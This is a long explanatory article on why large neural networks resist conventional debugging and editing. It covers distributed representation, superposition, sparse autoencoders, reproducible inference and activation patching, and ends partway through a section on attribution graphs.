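# Why large neural networks resist conventional software monitoring and control, and what operators can still do

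## Programs, trained networks and the argument that networks cannot be managed as software

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which a training procedure sets by comparing the function's outputs with examples. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have billions of these values, and some have trillions. Companies run them inside ordinary software products, and many of the people responsible for those products learned to find and fix faults in programs that somebody wrote line by line. A number of engineers and commentators argue that these skills do not apply to networks. They say nobody can trace a network's error to one place, repair that place and show that everything else still works. They conclude that operators (whoever develops, hosts or uses the network and answers for its behaviour)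 can only measure how often it errs and train it differently.

### Repairing a conventional program

Suppose an online shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and a customer with a basket of exactly £50 complains about being charged for delivery. The engineer first reproduces the fault by entering the same basket on a test copy of the shop. She then runs the program under a debugger, which pauses it at a chosen line and shows the values it holds at that moment. When the program reaches the function that sets the delivery charge, the total is 50.00, so the earlier arithmetic is correct. The function still returns a charge, so the fault is inside it. One line there checks whether the total is "greater than" 50, when the check should be "greater than or equal to".

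She changes the one symbol, then unit-tests the function by running it by itself with totals of 49.99, 50.00 and 50.01. Next she reruns all the team's existing tests to catch regressions, cases that worked before the change but fail after it. She adds the £50 basket to those tests so that the fault cannot return unnoticed.

Two conditions made this easy. The function had a clear boundary, which let her rule out the rest of the program by checking the function's inputs and outputs, and she knew the right answer from the shop's rule. *Engineering Reliable Deep Learning Systems* (Santhanam, Farchi and Pankratius, 2019) treats both conditions as central to traditional practice, in which the units of a program need clear boundaries and expected behaviours that the designers know in advance, and a bug is by definition a deviation from the expected behaviour.

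Real debugging is often messier than this. Boyd Kane's essay *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* (2025) lists beliefs that people rightly hold about ordinary software, such as that careful reading of the code will reveal a bug's cause and that a fixed bug stays fixed. Kane concedes that these beliefs fail for distributed systems, parallel code and programs that interact in complicated ways with human procedures. The comparison here is therefore between networks and conventional software at its most predictable.

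### How training makes a network

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, so named by loose analogy with the brain. It takes several numbers x₁, x₂, … xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one further learned number (the bias, b), and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Engineers arrange neurons in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The number of layers, their sizes and their connections make up the architecture. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. A neuron's activation is the number y it produces for a given input. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

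A language model turns text into numbers, passes them through its layers and produces a probability for each token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. Training uses a measure of how wrong this prediction is, called the loss. For language models, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability close to 1 gives a loss close to 0, while a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

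Nobody knows in advance which parameter values would make the loss small. Researchers therefore start with random ones, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) explains, and have the model predict the next word trillions of times, while a separate algorithm nudges the parameters after each attempt so that the right answer becomes slightly more likely. The nudge has two parts. Backpropagation computes, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased a little; the list of these rates is the gradient. Gradient descent then moves each parameter a short way in the opposite direction:

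new weight = old weight − η × (rate of change of the loss with respect to that weight)

The step size η is the learning rate, a hyperparameter that people choose rather than one learned in training. The review *Deep Learning Applied to Computational Mechanics* (2023) warns that people often use "backpropagation" to mean the whole learning procedure, although it only supplies the derivatives.

A single neuron with two inputs, weights of 0.5 and 0.3, no bias and the function f described above shows how training works. For the input (2, 1) it produces 1.3. If the right answer is 1.0 and the loss is the squared error, the loss is 0.09, and the gradient is 1.2 for the first weight and 0.6 for the second. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weights become 0.44 and 0.27, the output falls to 1.15 and the loss falls to 0.0225. But the neuron's output for the input (1, 0) also changes, from 0.5 to 0.44.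 If 0.5 was correct, reducing the error on the first example has introduced a small error on the second, because both outputs depend on the first weight. Training on a large dataset repeats this process on an enormous scale and ends with weights that work tolerably well on the examples as a whole.

Developers usually then fine-tune the model, training it further in the same way on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They may also adjust the weights according to people's ratings of the model's answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Fine-tuning changes the weights again and leaves no separate patch to remove or inspect later.

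### What people write and what training fills in

In his essay *Software 2.0* (2017), Andrej Karpathy compared training a neural network to compiling a program. In conventional software, people write source code and a compiler turns it into a program. Karpathy argued that a network's source code is the dataset, which defines the desired behaviour, plus the architecture, which gives a rough skeleton of the program. Training "compiles" the two into the finished weights. When the network fails on some rare kind of case, its developers add labelled examples of such cases and train again, rather than writing a new rule.

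The analogy leaves out the loss of a specification. A conventional team has a specification separate from the code and can check any output against it. In a 2019 paper about deep learning in general, Santhanam and colleagues point out that a network's makers often have only examples of inputs with their proper outputs, and no document that states the general relation between them. When an input is unlike any of the examples, it may be unclear whether an odd output is a fault. The difficulty is at least as great for a chatbot, because a question can have many acceptable answers.

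Neural networks still rely on a good deal of ordinary code. When the essay *AI is not Software* appeared on the forum LessWrong, several commenters objected that a network's output comes from a program executing instructions like any other, and that the weights are the data this program reads. They were right about the mechanics. The program that multiplies the numbers is short, and engineers can debug it in the usual way. But they cannot find the reason for a wrong answer about a drug dose, for example, in that program, because the answer depends on the weights, which nobody wrote.

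Even a fault in the hand-written part of a system can be hard to find when it shows up only as poor results from the trained model. *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues, 2018) draws on seven industrial machine-learning projects, some in production for more than ten years. In a property-valuation system for Swedish banks, someone tidying up the code accidentally switched on a setting that shuffled the data. The system didn't crash, but the model became much less accurate, and the team lost several days finding out why. In a weather-forecasting project, a network that compressed and reconstructed weather data gave very blurred results. The team ran several hundred experiments over two weeks before discovering that one step of the architecture threw away too much detail before the encoding began. Both faults, one in a line of code and the other in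 a design choice, had a definite location and repair. The engineers were slow to find them because, as Arpteg and colleagues observe, a single figure for the overall error may be the only information available during training.

### The argument in six steps

The claim that networks escape software engineering usually circulates in pieces. Put together, it runs as follows.

1. A network's behaviour does not reside in particular weights. Each behaviour depends on a great many weights, and each weight contributes to many behaviours.
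2. A complete record of a computation, with every weight and every activation, therefore does not explain why the network gave a particular output.
3. Nobody can change one behaviour by altering chosen weights without side effects that they cannot foresee.
4. Because the network has no parts with jobs of their own, engineers can test only the whole system.
5. Operators are left with measuring error and with changing the architecture, the hyperparameters or the data.
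6. Each of these changes acts on the whole network, and none guarantees the repair of a particular fault.

Most parts of this argument are old. According to Scientific American, Dean Pomerleau tried as a doctoral student to work out why his driving network had gone wrong, and found that it had not stored what it had learned in any one block of memory. He found the cause through extensive testing after inspection had failed. By 2018 Arpteg and colleagues could treat most of the argument as common experience. They wrote that a network's knowledge is distributed across its weights, so designers struggle to control where it stores anything. An engineer who set breakpoints would in practice have to inspect millions of parameters. They also repeated a slogan already common among machine-learning engineers, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", which applies to the training data, the number of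 layers and the learning rate alike. Limited transparency had affected five of their seven projects. In one, an oil company's engineers were highly reluctant to risk a bore hole costing more than a million dollars on a prediction that nobody could explain to them. These are practitioners' reports from their own projects, on networks far smaller than today's, and they show what working teams found hard rather than what is possible.

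Some steps of the argument could be false while others hold. The claims about tracing (2) and editing (3) both rely on the claim that behaviour is distributed (1), but neither strictly follows from it. Somebody may still be able to find and describe a pattern that involves thousands of weights. Researchers might also learn to trace a computation without learning to alter it cleanly, or find an alteration that works without understanding why. The list of remaining options (5) assumes that tracing and editing both fail, and that nothing useful can be done around the network while it runs. The claim that retraining guarantees no particular repair (6) would hold even if tracing succeeded, since knowing the cause of an error does not tell a developer how another round of training will affect it.

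### Boiten's case: emergence against compositionality

Eerke Boiten, Professor of Cyber Security at De Montfort University Leicester, has made a systematic case of this kind in an article for BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT. He spent the first twenty years of his research career in formal methods, which use mathematics and logic to specify what a system must do and prove that it does so. The central property in that field is compositionality. A system is compositional if people can understand the whole from what its parts mean and how they are combined, without looking inside the parts.

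Suppose a program finds names in a list by repeatedly halving it, and relies on another routine to sort the list first. Anyone checking the search needs to know only that the sorting routine returns an ordered list, not how it sorts. A different team can therefore write that routine, prove it correct and reuse it elsewhere. Boiten attributes most of the efficiency of software engineering to this separation, because teams can work in parallel and new users can have more confidence in a component that many people have already used in many settings.

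Boiten calls the behaviour of neural networks "emergent". A precise formula gives the behaviour of every neuron, but neither the formula nor the plan of connections helps much to explain what the whole network does. He remarks that his informal definitions of the two words are almost exact opposites. From this he argues that current systems have no internal structure that relates meaningfully to their function, so nobody can develop or reuse them as components. There are no descriptions at levels of abstraction between the weights and the task, so developers cannot work step by step. The systems have no explicit model of knowledge and no representation of reasoning, so they cannot be explained. In his view, a human supervisor adds little, because the only way to account for an output is to reason afresh from the same input. He concludes that testing the finished system is the only verification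 left, and that professionals should keep such systems out of serious applications.

The contrast is useful, but a network is compositional in the plain mathematical sense, since each layer applies a function to the output of the layer before it. According to Boiten, it lacks an equivalent of "returns an ordered list", a short statement of what a layer or group of neurons achieves that could stand in for the numbers inside it. Whether such statements exist is an empirical question, and Boiten asserts his answer more than he argues for it. Emergence, as he defines it, is also a matter of degree, because it depends on how much the parts help in an explanation, and that depends partly on what researchers have found so far. His definitions by themselves do not show that the missing descriptions can never be found.

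### Impossible in principle, or impossible so far

Boiten makes the strong claim that the tools for managing complexity fail "for foundational reasons", not because of a temporary gap in technology. *The Guardian* had made the same claim in its editorial of New Year's Day 2019, which *Deep Learning Applied to Computational Mechanics* reproduces at length. The editorial compared networks with airliners. After a crash, investigators can in theory reconstruct each small step that led to it, and programmers can debug conventional programs in the same way, however intricately the programs interact. Neural networks "can't even in principle be debugged that way". The editorial then makes a weaker claim, that reconstructing the process is quite impossible for networks "in their natural state", which leaves open what purpose-built instruments might achieve.

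*AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026), a single-author draft, gives an argument for the strong version. Engineers trust a device, Worden says, because they have a theory that predicts its outputs from its inputs and is much simpler than a list of all the cases. For a large network, he argues, the theory would be a catalogue of billions of connection weights, and engineers could get a prediction from it only by running the network. He adds that this limit would also apply to future engineers, and even to a superintelligent machine analysing the network. As an illustration, he describes a multiplier that looks up every product in a vast table of unknown origin, and he holds that the only theory of such a device is the table itself.

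The argument's weak point is the step from "the list of weights is one theory of the network" to "there is no shorter theory". If every entry in Worden's table is correct, a very short theory of the device exists, namely that it multiplies, and anyone free to read the table could discover and check it. The table looks hopeless only because nobody in the example is allowed to study it. Arpteg and colleagues made a similar point more carefully, writing that if a model is inherently irreducible, an accurate explanation of it will be as complex as the model. That is surely right, but the conclusion depends on the model being irreducible.

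The weak version of the argument is only that present tools are inadequate. Most of what Arpteg and colleagues report fits this version. They blame the two weeks lost on the weather project on a lack of easy debugging tools, and they call the field immature. Kane also leans this way on tracing, since he credits the AI company Anthropic with partial progress, with significant gaps, in finding out why its models behave as they do. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers can read every parameter and activation of a model but cannot use those numbers to predict its response to a new prompt. But they have worked out how models carry out some simple tasks, and Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, judged in 2025 that the field was well ahead of where it had been five years earlier.

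Testing the two versions requires different evidence. A single convincing case in which researchers traced an output of a large network to its causes, or altered one behaviour and left the others intact, would refute the strong version. It would count much less against the weak version, which is about how much of a network anyone can explain, how reliably and with how much effort. Even if the strong version is false, an operator with a faulty system still faces the limits that the weak version describes.

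### Three kinds of operator

How much this matters to an operator depends on what the operator can access. A developer trains the network and has everything that went into it. A host downloads weights that someone else trained and published, then runs them on its own machines. An interface customer sends text to a provider's computers and receives text back, but cannot see the network.

| Operator | Can read | Can change |
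|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, activations, training data, records of training | Architecture, hyperparameters, data, weights, everything around the network |
| Host | Weights and activations | Weights, by fine-tuning or direct editing; inputs, and the software around the network |
| Interface customer | Its own inputs and the outputs it gets back | Inputs, the settings the provider exposes, and its own software around the interface |

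The distinctions between customers, hosts and developers are not always clear in practice. Some providers let customers submit examples for fine-tuning, so customers can change a network's behaviour without seeing its weights. Some publishers of weights also release the training data, which brings a host's access closer to a developer's. Developers have access to their training data, but it can be too large for a person to read. Kane calculates that FineWeb, a popular training dataset, holds about 11.25 trillion words, which would take a person more than 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute.

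The fifth step of the argument, which lists architecture, hyperparameters and data, thus describes only the developer's situation. A host cannot redo the original training, but it can read and alter the weights, so it has a direct interest in whether tracing and editing work. An interface customer can change nothing on the list, but can respond to a wrong answer by rewording the request, checking or blocking the output, moving to another model or complaining to the provider. Many customers rely on rewording. Boiten sceptically calls the hope behind this "LLM-functionalism", the idea that describing a function to a language model in plain words amounts to implementing it.

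## Distributed representation: why single parameters have no separate jobs

A local representation stores each item in its own place. In an address book, for example, each phone number has its own line, so crossing out one line removes only that number. In a distributed representation, each feature involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this noun is plural". Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Irvine, used a memorized phone number as an example in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016). He said its first digit is probably in a bunch of synapses, not far from the other digits, but no well-defined sequence of bits encodes the number.

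Each weight affects many features because each neuron takes part in many features. If a neuron takes part in fifty features, changing the weight between it and a later neuron alters how that later neuron responds to all fifty.

Distributed representation does not depend on size, and even a network with only two neurons can have it. Worden's multiplication table would still be local with a trillion entries, because an engineer could correct one wrong product without changing any of the others.

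A neural network differs from a compiled program whose source code and comments are missing, although Karpathy's comparison of training with compiling might suggest that the two are alike. The compiled program has lost the names of things, but it still consists of instructions that each do one small job. The compiler also kept much of the programmer's division of the program into parts, whereas training had no such division to keep.

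"Distributed" does not mean random. Given the same text, the network computes the same probabilities, apart from tiny rounding differences. A chatbot can answer the same question differently because it usually picks each token by chance, using those probabilities. The weights start out random, but training adjusts them to work together, so shuffling them would ruin the network.

### Neurons with several meanings

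Some neurons do have a clear job. In the image classifier InceptionV1, many neurons in the early layers respond to simple visual features such as curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study by researchers at Anthropic and Harvard. Many neurons instead respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

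One explanation is that features correspond to directions rather than to neurons. The activations of a layer with n neurons are a list of n numbers, or a point in a space of n dimensions. Each neuron is one axis of that space, but a feature can lie along any direction, including one that slants across many axes. Some of the evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside a model. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen". When several features are active at once, the activations are the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength:

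h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

Here h is the list of activations, xᵢ is the strength of feature i and Wᵢ is its direction. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting these directions overlap slightly.

Researchers have not settled on a definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They used the third, though they admitted that it is slightly circular.

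### Three features in two neurons

A very small network can show what superposition does to repairs. Suppose that three features, A, B and C, share two neurons, and that their directions are 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2), C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The two neurons hold the sum of whatever is active, so they can take negative values. Three output neurons recover the features. The output for A multiplies each of the two activations by the corresponding number in A's direction, adds the products and sets any negative result to zero. The outputs for B and C do the same with their own directions.

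| Active features | Activations of the two neurons | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−1/2, √3/2) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | (−1/2, −√3/2) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | (1/2, √3/2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the network reads it back perfectly. With A and B both active, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, and with all three active they cancel out.

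Suppose an engineer wants to delete A. A lies entirely along the first neuron, so she switches that neuron off. A's reading drops to zero, but the readings for B and C also fall, from 1 to 0.75. Switching off the second neuron instead would have left A unchanged but made B and C indistinguishable, because either one would produce a reading of 0.25 for both B and C.

Individual weights also have more than one job. The output for B receives the first neuron's value through a weight of −1/2. This weight adds 1/4 to B's reading when B is active and subtracts 1/2 when A is active, which helps keep B's output low. Labelling it "the weight for B" would leave out its role when A is active.

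The engineer can still delete A by setting to zero only the weights from the two neurons to A's output. The readings of B and C then stay exactly as they were for every combination of inputs. So an edit to a distributed network can be local, provided the editor knows the directions and which weights use them. This edit is clean because the toy network has only one output that uses A, and that output does nothing else. In a large network, many later neurons may use the same feature for different purposes, and the editor would have to find all of them.

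### Why training produces shared codes

Sharing neurons reduces accuracy when features coincide, so whether it works better than leaving a feature out depends on how often the features occur. Suppose each of the three features is independently either absent or present at full strength, and the loss is the squared error summed over the three readings. The alternative to the triangle is to give A and B a neuron each and drop C, which causes an error whenever C is present. If each feature is present 5% of the time, dropping C gives an average loss of 0.05. The triangle makes no error unless two or three features coincide, and its average loss is about 0.004. If each feature is present half the time, features often coincide, and the triangle does slightly worse than dropping C, at 0.56 against 0.5.

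Gradient descent follows the loss, so it tends to produce shared codes when features are sparse, meaning each is usually absent. Features of language are often sparse. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King. They trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two neurons and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

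The trade-off is easiest to see in the loss of a network that lacks the step of setting negative readings to zero. In simplified form it is

loss ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features at full length, and the second grows as their directions overlap. In this network overlapping never pays. Setting negative readings to zero changes the balance, because two directions more than 90 degrees apart no longer disturb each other when only one of the features is active.

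A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. If "nearly perpendicular" means that the cosine of the angle between any two directions lies between −ε and ε, a standard argument about randomly chosen directions shows that the space holds at least about e^(nε²/4) of them. With 4,096 dimensions and ε = 0.1, which keeps every angle within 6 degrees of a right angle, this lower bound is about 28,000 directions. With ε = 0.2, or within 12 degrees, it is about 6 × 10¹⁷.

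The network cannot use all its features at the same time. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, positive or negative, so each active feature slightly shifts the readings of the others. With 100 other features active at full strength, these shifts partly cancel and change any one reading by about 0.16, where a feature at full strength reads 1. With 10,000 active, the change would be about 1.6, which is larger than the reading itself.

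Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and they suspected that the neat polygons were partly a product of their toy model. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), which also used small networks, with 1,000 possible features, found that more frequent features tend to be better represented and that most features are represented either almost fully or hardly at all. It also found that weight decay, a hyperparameter that pulls weights towards zero during training, is a good way to change the degree of superposition. The people who set up the training therefore have some influence over how much features overlap, at least in toy networks.

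Unlike the three-feature example, real language models are also redundant. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have found many separate clusters of components doing exactly the same thing. Researchers have also seen other components take over the work of a part they had switched off. An engineer who disables a component and sees no change therefore cannot conclude that the component was idle.

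### Looking for structure with sparse autoencoders

In *Does current AI represent a dead end?*, Boiten denied that neural networks have "internal structure that relates meaningfully to their functionality". If superposition is roughly right, they could have such structure without showing it in single neurons, and researchers would need a tool that recovers the directions.

Since 2023 the most popular such tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. Researchers run a language model over a large body of text and record the activations h at one layer. They then train the autoencoder to copy each h by way of a much longer list of numbers, z, in which nearly every entry is zero:

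z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder (the first line) turns the activations into the long list, and the decoder (the second) rebuilds an approximation ĥ from it. Training minimises

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

so the autoencoder has to copy accurately while keeping few entries active. The number λ sets the balance between the two aims. Some versions, known as TopK, drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest entries. Each entry of z has a direction in the decoder, and researchers hope that it matches a feature the language model really uses. Trained on enough activations from the two-neuron example, a successful autoencoder with three entries would find the three directions 120 degrees apart.

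To learn what an entry stands for, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and write a description, often with the help of another language model. They can test the description by checking whether it predicts the entry's activity on new text. Early work on small models found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model made by Anthropic. The software developer Simon Willison noted in a blog post of the same title that the researchers had extracted millions of understandable features, including one for sycophantic praise and another for sarcastic praise.

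*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also provides direct evidence from ordinary neurons, using Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers studied how the model makes verbs agree with their subjects ("The parents are", "The parent is"). They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on the choice between the two verb forms, then left the highest-ranked ones working and fixed all the others at their average activations. With about 200 neurons working, the model preferred the right form almost as strongly as the whole network did. Fixing those 200 and leaving the rest free almost abolished the preference. Earlier researchers had usually examined a layer's output, where its neurons' activations are already mixed together. Examining the activations before mixing required about a hundred times fewer units. On this task, an explanation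 based on single neurons was as compact as one based on autoencoder features.

These results refute Boiten's claim as he worded it, because a group of 200 neurons that controls grammatical agreement is internal structure that relates meaningfully to what the model does. His wider point about components still holds. The test covered only subject–verb agreement, a narrow task with a right answer, and used simple template sentences. A software team that reuses a sorting routine relies on a guarantee that it works on every list, but nobody has a comparable guarantee about what those 200 neurons do on all other text.

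### Errors, splitting and unstable features

The autoencoder's copy is never exact. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) report in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that fully trained autoencoders explained about 85% of the variance in real models' activations, leaving about 15% out of the copy. Replacing the real activations with the copy therefore disturbs the model even before anyone edits a feature. Researchers can avoid this by adding the missing part back, so that only the chosen feature changes, but that part remains unlabeled and they cannot say what it contains.

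The features also depend on the size of the autoencoder. A larger one may split a single feature into several more specific ones. In another failure, called absorption, a general feature does not activate on some inputs it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, an autoencoder might have one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion", and the general feature may then not activate on "lion". This matters for using features as alarms, because an inactive feature does not show that the information is absent.

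Repeated training runs also produce different sets of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 entries in each autoencoder, the two runs shared only 30% of their features. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, they shared 42%, and even among nine runs, about 35% of the features appeared in only one. Many of these one-off features had good descriptions. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

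The disagreement may be less serious than those percentages suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an old and small model, and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. Their autoencoders had only 16,384 entries, and Paulo and Belrose had already seen overlap fall as autoencoders grow, so the two results are compatible. More usefully, they found that removing the unstable features did little harm to the copy or to the model's predictions, even when they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. As a group, the unstable features also covered much the same region of the space in every run. The runs differed largely in the axes they used within that region, much as two surveyors might lay differently rotated grids over the same field.

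A more difficult objection is that good scores may not show that an autoencoder has found real features. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations, each consisting of 100 numbers, from 3,200 known directions, some of which occurred far more often than others. All four autoencoder designs they tested explained about 71% of the variation, yet three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost exclusively the most frequent. The TopK design did best, with 43%. Because these methods tend to miss rare features, a good score gives little assurance to an operator worried about a rare and dangerous behaviour.

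Researchers compared autoencoders trained on real models with versions in which some of the parts were fixed at random values or had to stay close to them. The restricted versions scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions predicted activity, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted changes to the model's answers. One restricted version was not entirely random, since its directions could move up to 37 degrees from their starting points, which leaves considerable room for learning. Still, tests that hardly distinguish the restricted versions from the fully trained one cannot show that the latter has found the model's own features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found similar problems in the standard suite of tests. At one setting, two of its measures got worse the longer an autoencoder trained. Chanin traces the difficulty to the fact that nobody knows a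 language model's true features, so an autoencoder's results cannot be checked against them.

### Use in practice

Autoencoders have also disappointed in practical work. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike the training examples. Autoencoder features did worse than a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations fitted to labelled examples, and the team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a conference paper from the same year, found that autoencoders occasionally beat simpler methods on single datasets but did not do so consistently. It left open whether they help with other tasks. The probes' success also counts against Boiten's claim, because a weighted sum can detect harmful intent only if the activations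 carry it in an accessible form.

By October 2026, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues had surveyed 138 studies for *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They advise starting with a well-tuned probe when researchers already know what to look for. To control a model's output, they suggest first trying a direction taken directly from the activations. In one benchmark on making a model answer in a chosen language, such directions scored 84.5 and autoencoder features scored 42.3, although the two methods acted on different layers. An autoencoder is more attractive when researchers do not yet know what to look for and want a vocabulary they can reuse across many questions.

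Lamsiyah and colleagues also warn against treating a successful edit as an explanation. In one case they describe, researchers copied part of one computation into another and changed the model's answer as intended. The direction they used combined a component that tracked the concept but had no effect on the output with another that could affect the output but was normally inactive. By joining the two, the edit changed the answer through a route the model had not been using. To find the route a model uses, researchers have to trace how one feature influences the next for a particular input, as attribution graphs attempt to do.

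## Tracing a network's computation step by step

Tracing a network's output can mean producing any of three things. A record lists every operation the network performed. A causal trace identifies the internal states that change the output when altered. An explanation lets a person understand why the network gave this answer and not another. When the engineer at the online shop paused her program, the debugger gave her all three at once, because the value 50.00 next to a line that tests for "greater than 50" was enough to explain the fault. With a network, researchers have to work to get each one separately.

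Anyone who has a network's weights can record every step of its computation. In a model that uses all its parameters for every token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore performs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token, or 7 × 10¹³ for a 500-token answer. Checking one operation per second without stopping would take about 2.2 million years. Even a much shorter record would be little help. A typical entry would show that an activation of 0.37 in layer 41 was multiplied by a weight of −0.012, which lowered a sum by 0.0044. Such entries would be correct but wouldn't show why the model got a drug dose wrong.

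### Replaying a failure

Operators don't store records of that size during normal operation. To get one, they rerun the failed request, as the shop's engineer did with the £50 basket. This helps only if the network gives the same answer again, and it may not, because chatbots usually pick each token by chance. A host can switch off random sampling so that the model always produces the most probable token, but the answers can still differ.

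*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, shows how much a model's answers to the same prompt can vary even with sampling off. The company's engineers gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

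The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the routines that multiply and add split up their sums differently depending on the size of the batch. The numbers computed for one user's request therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can decide which one the model produces, and every later token depends on that choice. Many engineers had blamed the graphics processors, whose cores work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that a model's ordinary computation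 avoids the operations in which finishing order matters, and that a server given exactly the same set of requests returns exactly the same answers.

The engineers wrote routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new routines were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a test with a smaller model. Developers of SGLang, a program for serving language models, later cut the extra time to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The slowdown can be worse on a busy server. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for exact repeatability forced its whole batch through the slower routines and cut output by 56%, and suggested that this may be why operators mostly keep the method for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) gets repeatable answers by padding batches to controlled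 shapes, with 15–324% more output than the 2025 method. *Vosti* (2026) points out that repeatable arithmetic is not quite enough, because the serving program may give the same routines different inputs by cutting a long prompt into pieces or reusing stored results from an earlier request.

A host can replay a failure exactly if it keeps the prompt, the settings and the same versions of the weights and software, and if it was already running the repeatable routines when the failure occurred. If it switches them on only after a complaint, the replay adds numbers in a different order from the original run and may not reproduce the faulty answer. A customer who uses the model through an interface can replay failures this way only if the provider offers it.

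### Activation patching

Once a computation repeats reliably, researchers can interfere with it and see what changes. The standard experiment is activation patching, which uses two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers. For example, the correct completion of "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" is Austin, but replacing Dallas with Oakland changes it to Sacramento.

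The researchers run the Dallas prompt and save its activations. They then run the Oakland prompt, but at one layer and one token position they overwrite the activations with those from the Dallas run, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. If the answer moves towards Austin, the overwritten activations carried something that the choice depends on. The usual measure compares the scores that the model gives the two candidate tokens before it turns scores into probabilities:

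share restored = (patched lead − Oakland lead) / (Dallas lead − Oakland lead)

Suppose Austin leads Sacramento by 4 points in the Dallas run and trails by 4 in the Oakland run. If a patch at layer 20 gives Austin a lead of 2, it has restored (2 + 4)/(4 + 4), or 75%, of the difference. Repeating this for every layer and position gives a map of where the relevant information is at each layer. For 80 layers and ten positions, that takes 800 runs, which a computer can do without supervision.

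Such a map traces causal effects but doesn't show what the activations represent. A strong effect at layer 20 could mean that the model has computed "Texas" by then, or that it has already selected "Austin". The absence of an effect is just as ambiguous because language models are so redundant. Patching also combines activations that might never otherwise occur together, so it can succeed in the misleading way that Lamsiyah and colleagues warn about.

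### How researchers build an attribution graph

Researchers use attribution graphs to try to name the intermediate steps as well as locate them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and describe it in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). It applies to transformers, the architecture of nearly all large language models. A transformer alternates two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information from one token's position to another's. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers contain the neurons discussed so far and process each position separately. Both kinds read from and add to the residual stream, a running list of activations at each position.

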